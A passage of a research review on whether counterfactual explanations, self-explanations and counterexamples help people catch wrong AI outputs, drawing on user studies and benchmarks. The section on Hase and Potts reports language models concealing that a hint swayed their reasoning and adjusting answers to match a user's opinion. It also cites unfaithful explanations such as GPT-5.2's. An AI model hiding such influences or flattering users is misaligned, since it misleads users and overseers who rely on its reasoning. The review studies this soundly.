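*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, is the clearest proposal to give people falsifying conditions. It argues that AI agents that produce knowledge should structure their claims so that others can prove them wrong. On request, an agent would explain what evidence and tools it used, how it weighed conflicting evidence, and "the conditions under which its conclusion would no longer hold". Marchal, Chan and colleagues compare this explanation to the methods section of a scientific paper.

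The proposal sets out principles and does not report an experiment. Its wording is also ambiguous, because a conclusion might "no longer hold" either when it has become false or when the agent would no longer reach it. The manager needs to know what would make the conclusion false, but an account of the agent's reasoning would more naturally show what would lead the agent to a different conclusion. The proposal also relies on users to ask, and people who already believe an answer are the least likely to do so, even though they most need a test when the answer is wrong.

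A search of preprints from 2025 onwards found no experiment that gave reviewers explicit "wrong if" statements and measured which answers they accepted, but the search was too narrow to show that none exists. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) tabulates experiments that tested many other aids, including explanations, sources and notes that the AI had no data, and looked at whether people doubted, checked and relied on AI answers.

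The closest evidence is therefore indirect. With the self-contradictory trivia explanations and the maze path that changed colour, people could carry out the test without opening another document. Experiments with counter-explanations are also related, but a counter-explanation can give a reason for doubt without giving anything to check.

In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, participants who had only the relevant passages tended to reject too many right answers. "Wrong if" statements might backfire in a similar way, by making reviewers warier of every answer without leading them to check any. Researchers could distinguish wariness from checking by recording which conditions people looked up.

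## Do counterfactual explanations help people reject wrong outputs?

Counterfactual explanations may help people reject wrong outputs, but the evidence is limited. In the experiment with the most detailed results on this, people who saw these explanations rejected more wrong outputs and also more right ones. Most other experiments measured something else, such as whether people could predict what a model would do or how much they trusted it, but people can do both and still miss its mistakes.

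### A refused loan

Suppose a bank approves a loan if 2 × income − 3 × debt is at least 40, with both amounts in thousands. An applicant with an income of 50 and a debt of 22 scores 100 − 66 = 34, so the bank refuses. With an income of 53, or a debt of 20, the applicant would have scored exactly 40 and got the loan.

Both statements are counterfactual explanations as defined in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017). Such an explanation gives the input values that led to an output, and other values that would have led to a different output if everything else had stayed the same. Ideally, it changes the inputs as little as possible. Wachter and colleagues wrote mainly for people affected by automated decisions, who may want to understand a refusal, challenge it or get a better result next time. A reviewer instead has to work out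 whether the refusal was correct.

Anyone can find the loan counterfactuals by hand. For a complicated model, Wachter and colleagues search for the changed input *x′* that solves

min over *x′*, max over *λ*: *λ* × (*f*(*x′*) − *y′*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*)

Here *x* is the applicant's real data, *f*(*x′*) is the model's output for the changed data, and *y′* is the target output, such as a score of 40. The squared term, weighted by *λ*, penalizes missing the target, and *d*(*x*, *x′*) penalizes moving away from the real data. The search adjusts *x′* and keeps the model's weights fixed, unlike training, which fits the weights to the data.

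To measure the distance *d*, Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each input by how much that input normally varies, then adding up the results:

*d*(*x*, *x′*) = Σ |*xₖ* − *x′ₖ*| / MAD*ₖ*

MAD*ₖ* is the median absolute deviation of input *k*, the median distance between people's values and the middle value. A change in income counts for less if people's incomes differ widely. Suppose the MAD is 12 for income and 4 for debt. Raising the applicant's income by 3 then counts as 3/12 = 0.25, and cutting the debt by 2 counts as 2/4 = 0.5, so the search returns the change in income.

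The search begins with a small *λ* and raises it in steps. At *λ* = 0.003, the penalty for missing the target score is so small that the best solution leaves the applicant's data unchanged. At 0.01 the best income is 51.96, which gives a score of 37.9, and at 0.1 it is 52.90, which gives 39.8. The search stops when the score is close enough to the target. The "max over *λ*" in the formula describes the limit of this process, where the penalty for even a tiny miss would be infinite. A bank would aim slightly above 40 to make sure the suggested change brings approval.

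With a complicated model, the search can get stuck on a solution that no small adjustment improves, even when a better one exists. Wachter and colleagues therefore run the search from several random starting points and keep the best result. They suggest the other results can serve as additional explanations. This method requires running the model many times, whereas a language model can write a counterfactual about itself without those repeated runs.

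### Choosing which counterfactual to show

The applicant could also have got the loan with smaller changes to both inputs. All three options in this table bring the score to exactly 40.

| Income | Debt | Distance if the MAD of debt is 4 | Distance if the MAD of debt is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | 22 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 50 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 51.5 | 21 | 0.375 | 0.225 |

If debts vary more among the bank's customers, with a MAD of 10 instead of 4, the closest counterfactual changes debt instead of income, even though the applicant and the rule are the same. The result also depends on the distance formula. With unweighted squared distance, the search would change both inputs a little, to an income of 50.92 and a debt of 20.62. Wachter and colleagues prefer to add up absolute changes because this tends to alter only a few inputs, which makes the explanation easier to understand.

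Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, add the condition that every change in an explanation must be necessary, so that no smaller group of those changes would be enough. An income of 53 together with a debt of 20 fails this test, because either change alone would have been enough. The third option in the table, an income of 51.5 and a debt of 21, passes because either change alone would give a score of only 37. All three options in the table therefore remain valid, and someone still has to choose among them.

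The choice of explanation can determine whether a reviewer finds a mistake. Suppose the applicant owes only 17, but the bank is still counting a credit card that the applicant has paid off. The correct score is 100 − 51 = 49, so the refusal is wrong by the bank's own rule. A reviewer who reads that a debt of 20 would have led to approval may check the debt record and find the old card. A reviewer who reads only about the income may check a payslip, find the figure correct, and uphold the refusal.

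Wachter and colleagues regard this as an important use of counterfactuals. A person looking for bad data might otherwise have to check tens of thousands of records, but a counterfactual gives them at least one figure that mattered. In the example, it also shows what would make the refusal wrong, which is that the applicant really owes 20 or less. But this works only if the reviewer accepts the rule and doubts the data.

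### Why none of them shows whether the applicant would repay

The counterfactuals are less useful if the reviewer doubts the rule itself. The formula includes the model's output and the applicant's data, but nothing about repayment. Two applicants with an income of 50 and a debt of 22 would get the same explanations, even if one would have repaid the loan and the other would have defaulted. The reviewer can confirm each explanation by rerunning the rule with the new figures, but this check succeeds whether or not the refusal was a mistake.

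Wachter and colleagues accept this limit. They compare a counterfactual to a statement about what someone believes, which need not match reality. In their example, someone might trust a person for being a Capricorn. It may be true that a different birthday would remove that trust, but this doesn't make Capricorns trustworthy.

Fernández-Loría and colleagues also distinguish a decision, such as refusing credit, from a prediction, such as that the applicant will default. If the interest rate is high enough, a bank may lend to someone who is fairly likely to default. An explanation of a refusal may therefore concern the bank's profits as much as the applicant's reliability.

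A counterfactual may still give the reviewer a hint by showing that a small change would reverse the decision. Such close decisions may be wrong more often, so a reviewer could look harder at a score of 34 than at a score of 5. But a confidence score could give the same hint more directly, and a model can be badly wrong about a case far from the threshold.

### When a counterfactual exposes an error

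A counterfactual can expose a faulty model when it shows that the output depends on something irrelevant. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. They then asked what would have given each student an average prediction. One Black student with a below-average prediction would have received an average one if they had been white and had scored 33.5 on the exam instead of 28. For a white student with a low prediction, only the exam score had to change. A reviewer can see that race affected the Black student's prediction without knowing how either student will do.

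Even if a counterfactual leaves race unchanged, race may still have affected the output, because each counterfactual reveals only some of the inputs that matter. In the loan example, the explanation about income does not mention debt, although debt counts heavily in the rule. Wachter and colleagues add that statistics on many decisions are better for finding systematic bias than explanations of single decisions.

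There is some evidence that counterfactual explanations, which say how the input would have to change to get a different output, help people notice unfair decisions. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) describes an earlier study in which they helped people spot unfairness in particular cases better than other explanations did. But an unfair prediction can still be correct. If a model predicts a low grade for a student because the student is Black, the student might still get that grade.

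A counterfactual can also reveal that a model has learned a relationship backwards. *Show Me How* (Bhattacharya, Vanherwegen and Verbert, 2025) gives the example of a model that estimates diabetes risk. A counterfactual for a young, overweight patient might suggest exercising less, because that would lower the predicted risk. The paper recommends using rules to filter out such advice. This makes sense for a patient who might act on it, but the same filter would hide evidence of a faulty model from a reviewer. The paper's experiment with 34 people examined whether a chatbot could turn counterfactuals into useful advice, and did not directly measure over-reliance.

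Some strange counterfactuals come more from the search method than from the model. When Wachter and colleagues used a plain squared distance on the law school data, the search changed one student's earlier grade average from 3.7 to −1.6 and another's from 2.7 to 8.4. Grade averages cover a much smaller range than exam scores, so these impossible changes counted as small. With images, a change that people can barely see can make a model name a completely different object. Such a change shows that the model is fragile, but gives the reviewer no feature to check against the picture.

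Conversely, an output is suspect if it doesn't depend on a decisive fact. Suppose the bank approves an applicant with an income of 60 and a debt of 22, who scores 54, and the reviewer learns that the applicant has just lost their job. If the reviewer changes "employed" to "unemployed" and the score stays at 54, there is good reason to distrust the approval, because the rule doesn't account for a fact that affects repayment.

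A standard counterfactual is a poor way to find this kind of fault because it lists only the inputs that would change the output. Some of the inputs it omits may be ones that should matter. The reviewer has to choose the decisive fact and test it, which requires knowing what should matter and being able to rerun the model. Wachter and colleagues note that their method is compatible with an earlier proposal to let consumers enter hypothetical changes to their credit histories and see the effect.

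### Learning to predict the model

Warren and colleagues tested whether counterfactuals help people learn how a system behaves. They showed 127 people an app that judged whether drivers were over the legal alcohol limit, based on how much they had drunk, their weight, their gender, how long they had been drinking and whether their stomach was full. In the first 40 cases, participants guessed the app's judgment and then saw the answer. One group also saw a counterfactual, for example that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units of alcohol instead of 4. A second group read the cause (John was over the limit because he drank 4 units), and a third read only that he was over the limit. Everyone then judged 40 new cases without feedback.

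| | Counterfactual | Cause | Outcome only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses that matched the app | 63.6% | 61.4% | 59.0% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 27.8 | 22.8 | 25.9 |
| Trust in the system | 26.2 | 20.2 | 23.1 |

Across both halves of the experiment, counterfactuals improved people's guesses by 4.6 percentage points compared with seeing only the outcome (*p* = 0.003). The difference between counterfactuals and causes could be due to chance. People were more satisfied with counterfactuals than with causes, and trusted the system more, but neither rating was reliably higher than in the group that saw only the outcome.

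Warren and colleagues counted a guess as correct if it matched the app, so the experiment could not test whether people catch errors. If the app had been wrong about a driver, a participant who had learned its behaviour perfectly would have repeated the mistake and been marked correct. Knowing how a model behaves helps a reviewer find its errors only if the reviewer also knows something about the right answer. An experienced police officer might notice that the app leaves out an important factor, but someone who learned about alcohol limits from the app would have nothing to compare its answers with.

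People's feeling that they understand a system is even weaker evidence. Warren and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with an app that recommended insulin doses. People who saw rules contrasting the recommended dose with another felt they understood the app better, but they were no better at predicting its recommendations and tended to follow its advice even when it was wrong.

### Relying on the model more often

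A newer type of counterfactual gives a range of values instead of a single one. For example, an explanation of a house price might be that the model would have predicted €50,000 less if the living area had been between 95 and 105 square metres. *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) compared these interval counterfactuals with ordinary ones, with scores for how much each feature mattered, and with no explanation. Each of the 236 participants saw one of these four versions and worked through three tasks using data on Dutch houses.

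In the first task, participants saw the AI's price for 20 houses, with or without an explanation, and estimated the true price. Those given interval counterfactuals made smaller errors than those given no explanation. Those given ordinary counterfactuals also made smaller errors, but the difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.079). Errors did not differ reliably between the three types of explanation. In the second task, participants had to predict the AI's price for 20 houses, and the four groups performed about equally well.

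The second task, which measured people's understanding of the model more directly, showed no benefit. Röber and colleagues describe the better price estimates as a sign that people understood the model, but people may instead have stayed closer to the AI's figure, which would improve their estimates whenever the AI was more accurate than they were.

In the third task, participants chose whether to let the AI estimate the price of each of 30 houses or do it themselves. A better score gave them a better chance of winning a gift card. People who had seen interval counterfactuals chose the AI more often than people who had seen no explanation. This difference disappeared for houses where the researchers had hidden three of the ten features.

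Participants usually made larger errors when they relied on themselves, so choosing the AI may often have been sensible. The experiment cannot show whether they chose it for the right houses, because they chose before seeing the AI's estimate and so had no output to reject. Röber and colleagues did not vary the model's accuracy, which they acknowledge they would need to do to learn whether the extra reliance was justified. If interval counterfactuals only make people more willing to use an AI, they could increase over-reliance, as justifications do.

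### Rejecting the model's mistakes

*Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI* (Lee and Chew, 2023) measured acceptance of right and wrong AI outputs separately. Seven therapists and ten people with no experience of stroke care watched videos of stroke patients raising a hand to the mouth as if to drink. The participants rated the quality of each movement, then saw an AI's rating with an explanation and could change their own.

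Everyone used two versions of the system, in random order. One showed a chart of the three features that most influenced the AI's rating, such as how far the patient had moved the shoulder. The other added a written counterfactual that gave the values of these features that would change the rating. In each version, the AI was right in three cases and wrong in five.

| Change when the system added counterfactuals | Therapists | Laypeople | Everyone |
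|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs accepted | 11 fewer of 35 | 28 fewer of 50 | 39 fewer of 85 |
| Right outputs accepted | 6 fewer of 21 | 4 fewer of 30 | 10 fewer of 51 |
| Discrimination | +3 points | +43 points | +26 points |

Counterfactuals reduced acceptance of wrong outputs by 46 percentage points, but they also reduced acceptance of right outputs by 20 points. The net gain in right decisions was 39 − 10 = 29 out of 136, or 21%. The paper's abstract describes this net gain as a 21% reduction in over-reliance.

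The therapists' ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones hardly changed, because they became more sceptical of both by almost the same amount. The laypeople seem to have improved a great deal, but other results in the paper make that less certain. After seeing a wrong output, the laypeople were less accurate than in their first ratings, by 18.0 points with the chart alone and 14.0 with counterfactuals. For therapists, the falls were 8.6 and 2.8 points. Wrong outputs therefore still lowered accuracy when people saw counterfactuals, and the drop was only about 4 to 6 points smaller than with the chart alone.

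Lee and Chew measured this accuracy with the F1 score, which is not directly comparable with acceptance rates. Even so, a 4-point difference is hard to reconcile with a 56-point fall in the laypeople's acceptance of wrong outputs. Part of that fall may reflect differences between the two versions in people's first ratings, made before they saw any counterfactual.

The AI was right in only three of the eight cases, which also made scepticism look more useful than it normally would. It would probably be right far more often in real use, since the same model scored 93 and 79 out of 100 on the two parts of the assessment when the researchers tested it on patients it had not seen. If people reacted in the same way to an AI that was right 80% of the time, adding counterfactuals would lower the share of right decisions by about 6.5 points (0.2 × 46 − 0.8 × 20, using unrounded figures). On the same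 assumption, counterfactuals would help overall only if the AI was right less than about 70% of the time.

Lee and Chew hoped that counterfactuals would make people think more analytically. Participants did take longer, averaging 75 seconds per decision instead of 57, but they also found the version with counterfactuals more frustrating and less useful. One therapist said the text could be "more confusing". Participants may have rejected more outputs because they had examined them carefully, or because an awkward explanation made the system look unreliable. The study also had no version that showed only the AI's output, so it can't establish whether counterfactuals are better than no explanation.

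Trust fell from about 74 out of 100 with the chart alone to 45 with counterfactuals. Lee and Chew consider the lower score better calibrated because the AI was right only 37.5% of the time. The same score would have looked too low if the AI had been right in six of eight cases. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, by contrast, counterfactuals led to more trust than causal explanations did. This suggests that the format and the task affect trust at least as much as the use of counterfactuals.

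### Newer tests with right and wrong outputs

Chae, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making*, used a design that rewards general scepticism less. Each of 179 people judged four predictions about loan applications, two right and two wrong, before and after seeing an explanation. The explanation was a counterfactual, a rule or a list of important features. The researchers told some participants that the AI was 96% accurate and others that it was 63%.

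With equal numbers of right and wrong predictions, people cannot raise their average score just by agreeing more or less often. They have to get better at telling right predictions from wrong ones. Chae and colleagues report that the explanation style and the stated accuracy had a significant effect. They measured agreement with the AI, confidence and correct decisions, so that result alone doesn't show that counterfactuals helped people reject wrong predictions.

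Chae and colleagues picked only four applications at random and showed them to every participant, so one unusually revealing or misleading explanation could sway the results. They also added made-up details, including income and credit score, to the real loan records, and generated half of these values at random. Some explanations may therefore have depended on details unrelated to the true outcome, which makes it hard to know what participants learned from them.

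In *How the different explanation classes impact trust calibration* (2023), Naiseh, Al-Thani and colleagues studied clinical decisions made with both correct and incorrect AI recommendations. They compared counterfactual explanations with three other types and with no explanation, and concluded that providing explanations can itself lead to over-reliance.

Mentioning an alternative answer may not be enough to make people more careful. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) tested explanations of why the AI had chosen one answer over another, which, unlike counterfactual explanations, did not describe how the input would have to change. People accepted wrong suggestions about as often as they did with an ordinary one-sided explanation. Whenever the AI was wrong, the explanation compared its answer with an even worse one,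 which made the AI's answer look better. Over-reliance was no lower when people gave their own answer first, perhaps because the explanation then argued directly that their answer was worse than the AI's.

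## Can a language model say what would change or refute its answer?

A language model can usually name some change to its input that would alter its answer. But when researchers in 2025 asked for the smallest such change, models mostly got it wrong. Newer models are fairly good at finding counterexamples to false claims, at least in programming. A reviewer can often check a counterexample without relying on the model.

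Stating what would change an answer takes different knowledge from stating what would refute it. A model that states it would have answered "no" if clause 14 had named only the landlord must predict its own behaviour on a lease it has not read. It must instead find the relevant text in the lease file to state that the second amendment deletes clause 14. A model could be good at one of these tasks and bad at the other.

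### Asking for the smallest change

A user can ask a language model for a counterfactual explanation of its prediction. For example, a model might predict that a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 is at high risk of heart disease, and add that it would have predicted low risk at 110. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such statements are true.

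Researchers can tell whether a change is the smallest possible only if they have the model's answer to every possible input. Mayne and colleagues therefore built three small datasets containing every combination of a few features. In the income task, the model saw only a person's age (17 to 96) and education level (24 options), which makes 80 × 24 = 1,920 people, and predicted whether each person earned more than $50,000. The other two tasks, on house prices (1,600 houses) and heart disease (1,936 patients), used four features each.

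The model made a prediction for every case. The researchers then asked it to change each case so that it would have made the opposite prediction. To check whether it would, they gave it the changed case in a separate conversation, where it could not see its earlier answer.

A change is valid if it flips the prediction, and minimal if no smaller change would. To measure the size of a change, the researchers divided the change in each feature by that feature's full range and averaged the results. Suppose a model predicts a low income for a 30-year-old, and the smallest change that flips the prediction is raising the age to 38. An answer of 34 is invalid because the prediction stays the same. An answer of 50 is valid but 12 years higher than necessary. With an age range of 79 years and a second feature left unchanged, that excess is (12/79 + 0)/2 = 0.076, or an average of 7.6% of each feature's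 range.

The researchers tested seven models: Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, two smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3.

| | Asked for any change | Asked for the smallest change |
|---|---|---|
| Valid changes, income task, average of all models | 97.1% | 36.3% |
| Exactly minimal changes, all tasks and models | 2.9% | 14.9% |
| Average overshoot of o3's valid changes (income, houses, heart disease) | 0.16, 0.42, 0.50 | 0.02, 0.01, 0.02 |

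When asked for any change, models often made an extreme one. To turn a cheaper house into one worth more than $1.5 million, o3 chose the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time. That house has 10,000 square feet and the maximum number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. o3 would have predicted a high price for it, but a reviewer learns almost nothing from this answer about which feature mattered or how much.

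When asked for the smallest change that would flip the prediction, models usually changed too little. The changes that did flip it were close to minimal, and in the income task about half were exactly minimal. But no model found the minimal change in more than 32% of cases on any task. A false claim about what would change the prediction could do more harm than a useless one. A doctor who reads that the risk would be low at a blood pressure of 110 will conclude that blood pressure decided the prediction, when the model might still predict high risk at that level.

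### Why the models got it wrong

Unstable answers can account for fewer than a tenth of Llama 3.3 70B's failures on the income task. Language models sometimes answer differently when a question is reworded, and nobody could predict exactly where such an answer would flip. Mayne and colleagues tested whether this explained the failures by putting the income question to the model in 50 different wordings. Its predictions varied only in a narrow band around the point where they flipped, and 91.4% of the changes that had originally failed also failed under all 50 wordings.

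Poor arithmetic may also have kept the weaker models from working out which change was smallest, but it does not explain o3's failures. When the researchers asked the models to pick the nearest of four cases, o3 was right every time and the two DeepSeek-R1 models at least 98% of the time. The other four scored between 58% and 72%.

The researchers then read 30 of the larger DeepSeek-R1 model's reasoning transcripts. The model compared the sizes of possible changes correctly, but it treated the prediction as if another system would make it and never addressed what its own prediction would be. Prompting it to do so, with a six-step plan, raised validity on the house task only from 21.4% to 23.3%. Mayne and colleagues suggest that ordinary training does not encourage this skill, because it never rewards models for predicting what they would do in a separate conversation.

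The main result also held for three other distance measures and 20 rewordings of the request, but the researchers checked this on only one model and one task. The datasets were deliberately simple, and Mayne and colleagues expect models to do worse on real cases with more features. That is plausible, but finding an exact numerical threshold may also be harder than changing an obviously decisive word in a text.

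Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested that kind of change by having ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models edit film reviews and pairs of sentences to reverse the models' own classifications. The share of edits that worked rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. The 2025 study found no clear link with ability, but all its models were larger than the weakest ones here, which had about a billion parameters.

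The edits stayed close to the original texts, but Kalyvas and colleagues did not establish whether smaller edits would also have flipped the model's classification. When they asked a model to name the key evidence before editing, its edits fell more often on words that people had marked as important but flipped the classification less often. A reviewer would probably have found these explanations more convincing, although they described the model less well.

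### What newer models reveal about themselves

Some of the same researchers later reached a more favourable conclusion with an easier test. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered a question, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. A second model then predicted, both with and without the explanation, what the first would answer about a similar patient who differed in one or two features.

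The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the second model is right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the gain is 0.06/0.20 = 30%. Across the 18 models, gains ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, and accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points.

Much of this benefit remained when the explanation came from a different model. The researchers replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family, and fell less for the other families. The models' own explanations therefore contained some information about themselves that the replacements lacked, but the replacements were about 90% as useful. Most of the benefit probably came from a sensible account of why anyone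 might give that answer.

About 5% to 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five of the models making predictions got the answer wrong after reading them. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, although anyone who believed the stated principle would have predicted that it would continue.

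Language models made all the predictions in this study. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) ran a similar test with both people and AI judges, and *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* describes that paper's results as positive.

These results qualify the 2025 finding without contradicting it. An explanation can help someone guess a model's answer about a similar patient even if the model cannot say exactly where its answer would change. None of the later studies repeated the smallest-change test on newer models, so the 36% figure applies to models from early 2025 and may understate what current ones can do.

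### Training a model to admit what influenced it

If models rarely learn to predict their own behaviour because nothing rewards it, developers could reward it directly. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, applied this approach to the reasoning a model writes before it answers. They added hints to questions, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favours one of the options. The hints used in training made one model, gpt-oss-120b, change its answer to general-knowledge questions 35% of the time.

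A second model read the reasoning and predicted what the first model would have answered without the hint. Hase and Potts rewarded reasoning that made this prediction correct. When the reasoning led to a wrong prediction, the model rewrote it to state the hint's influence, and the researchers trained on the rewritten version. They penalised the model only for hiding that it had followed a hint, not for following it.

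In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat her husband's last doughnut and adds that she thinks it was no big deal. Before training, the model answered that it was acceptable and did not mention her opinion as a reason. After training, it reasoned that eating the doughnut was wrong, said it would adjust its response to match her view, and again answered that it was acceptable. A property manager who asks, "The tenant can leave, right?" would also benefit from being told that the model had adjusted its answer to match the user's view.

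The main score combined the share of hint-driven answers that the second model caught with the share of other answers that it correctly cleared:

score = √(share caught × share cleared)

The score is the geometric mean of the share caught and the share cleared, so catching 50% and clearing 98% would give √(0.50 × 0.98) = 0.70. Training raised the score by 31 to 48 points on four sets of questions. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the share caught rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. Instructions alone worked less well than training, which beat the best instruction by 25 points for the largest model tested.

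Training the model to be open about hints helped much less with ordinary changes to a question, such as replacing "most" with "least", where predictions of its answers improved by only about 2 points. On two of the four sets of questions, that improvement came from the model's answers becoming easier to predict rather than from its reasoning becoming more informative. Training also barely helped with hints against an option, where the score rose from 53% to 57%, while for hints in favour of one it rose from 34% to 72%.

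Training can make a model's account of itself more accurate when developers know which influences to look for. This helps detect flattery or a leaked answer key, but a reviewer rarely knows in advance what might have misled a model. Hase and Potts also tested the reasoning only with AI readers, and did not ask models for the smallest change that would alter an answer.

### Finding a case that refutes a claim

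A model can refute a claim without knowing anything about itself. Programming is convenient for testing this ability because a single input can show that a program is wrong. In REFUTE, a 2025 benchmark, a model is given a programming competition problem and a subtly incorrect solution, and must write code that produces an input on which the solution fails. Software checks that the input obeys the problem's rules, then runs both the incorrect program and a correct one on it. The model succeeds if their outputs differ.

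For example, suppose a program has to choose the set of items with the highest total value that fits in a bag that holds 9 kg. It takes the item with the highest value per kilogram first. One item weighs 7 kg and is worth $8, and three others weigh 3 kg each and are worth $3 each. The program takes the $8 item, which leaves no room for the others, although the three smaller items would fit together and are worth $9. Anyone can confirm the mistake by hand, without knowing how the program works or who found the example.

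In the original tests, the best models found counterexamples for fewer than 9% of the incorrect programs, although their competition ratings suggested that they could solve around 48% of the problems themselves. The gap remained even when the models also saw a correct program. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) still cites these two figures, but they describe models from early 2025 and are out of date.

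Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *CodeHacker*, report much higher rates for newer models on a similar task.

| Model | Incorrect programs for which it found a failing input |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 64.8% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 51.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 without step-by-step reasoning | 23.8% |

The 9% and 65% rates are not directly comparable, because Shi and colleagues used different programs and gave the models more help, including tools for running code, methods for generating difficult inputs, and feedback after failed attempts. Removing the feedback lowered GPT-5-Mini's rate only from 51.4% to 46.6%, so feedback does not explain most of the difference. DeepSeek's rate fell without reasoning, which suggests that finding a counterexample depends heavily on working through what a program does. Stronger models have since appeared, so these scores probably understate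 what the best ones can do.

The counterexamples also showed that passing the existing tests was weaker evidence that a program was correct than it had seemed. On ordinary competition problems, 14.3% of incorrect programs passed the best earlier set of tests. Adding the new inputs reduced this to 3.7%, while the share of correct programs that passed stayed at about 96%.

Mathematical claims allow similar checks. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* uses short programs that check a proposed counterexample in tens of milliseconds. It also found signs that training models to refute claims helped them on unfamiliar kinds of problems. *Learning to Disprove* (2026) trained a model on theorems with a condition removed. For instance, removing "greater than 2" from "every prime number greater than 2 is odd" makes the statement false, with 2 as the counterexample. The trained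 model substantially outperformed existing ones at writing counterexamples that proof-checking software could verify.

A counterexample refutes only the exact claim it addresses. *Curriculum proof repair with learned counterexamples* (2026) describes a program that searches a list of prices for the best profit from buying once and selling later. An attempted proof that the program works included the claim that the best profit found so far is always at least as large as any profit possible in the whole list. This is false for prices of 5, 3 and 7, because the program starts with a best profit of 0, but buying at 5 and selling at 7 earns 2. The program may still be correct, since the proof needed a claim only about the prices already examined. In safety-case terms, the counterexample defeats a step in the argument but leaves the conclusion open.

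### What a reviewer can infer from each statement

In the lease case, an AI could make three statements that sound alike but need different checks.

| Statement | Check | What a successful check shows |
|---|---|---|
| "I would have answered no if clause 14 had named only the landlord." | Edit the lease and ask the model again in a new conversation | The model's answer changes with that wording. It may be right or wrong. |
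| "The answer is wrong if an amendment deletes clause 14." | Search the amendments | Finding one shows the answer is wrong. Finding none rules out one error. |
| "The second amendment deletes clause 14." | Read the second amendment | The answer is wrong, unless a later document restores the clause. |

If the manager can't rerun the model, the first statement is only a hint about what influenced it. The experiments give little reason to trust an exact threshold, such as the lowest income at which a model would approve a loan. A rerun shows whether the statement was true, so the model's self-knowledge no longer matters. It needs to be in a new conversation because a model that can see its earlier answer and explanation may stay consistent with them.

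The third statement needs the least trust because the manager can open the amendment. If the deletion is there, it doesn't matter whether the model found it by careful reading or by luck. A model that rarely finds a real counterexample can therefore still be useful when checking is quick, because software can discard the failed attempts and show the reviewer only those that work. But if each check takes a lawyer an hour, the same model would waste most of the lawyer's time.

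Some trust is still necessary. The manager must know that deleting the clause removes the tenant's right, just as the software in REFUTE needs a correct program to compare with the incorrect one. A person can work out the correct result by hand for a small example like the bag, but when a program processes a million records, a different output may show only that one of the two programs is wrong. With the second statement, the manager must also trust the model's choice of test.

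A reviewer should be more careful when a model reports that it found nothing wrong. Suppose 20% of programs are incorrect, and a model finds a counterexample for 65% of those. If it finds none for a given program, the chance that the program is incorrect falls from 20% to 0.20 × 0.35 / (0.20 × 0.35 + 0.80), or about 8%. If the model finds counterexamples for only 9% of incorrect programs, the chance falls only to 18.5%. Models could find counterexamples more often for ordinary mistakes, because Shi and colleagues chose incorrect programs that had already passed a weaker set of tests.

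## Does it help to show reasons against the answer?

Showing people reasons against an answer usually leads them to accept fewer wrong answers, but they often reject more right ones too. How much it helps depends on whether the reasons against wrong answers are better than the reasons against right ones, and on whether the reviewer can tell the difference. If a model writes a case against every answer, the existence of a case is not evidence that the answer is wrong.

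### Considering the opposite

In *Reasons for Confidence* (1980), the psychologists Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff asked people to answer general-knowledge questions and say how sure they were. People tend to be too sure. Writing down a reason why their answer might be wrong made their confidence more realistic, while writing down a reason in its favour made little difference.

Lord, Lepper and Preston argued in *Considering the opposite* (1984) that people make several errors of judgement because they fail to consider possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. They tested this by studying how people interpret new evidence about social issues and check their impressions of someone's personality. Getting people to consider the opposite reduced bias more than telling them to be fair. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer studied experts who saw a suggested figure before making an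 estimate, which normally pulls the estimate towards that figure. Experts who listed arguments against the figure were less influenced by it.

An AI's answer may influence a reviewer's judgement in much the same way, so a designer might have the system supply the opposing arguments. But a person who has to think of a reason against an answer learns something from how hard it is to find one. A reader can't learn this from a language model's argument, because the model can write a fluent paragraph against almost any answer.

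### Both sides of a factual claim

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) was one of the first studies to test this with a language model. Eighty people each judged 20 claims about facts in Wikipedia, half of them false. The claims came from a game in which the writers tried to fool other players. One group of 16 saw ChatGPT's verdict on each claim and its argument for that verdict. The verdicts were right for 78% of the claims. Another group saw two paragraphs side by side, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false, with no verdict.

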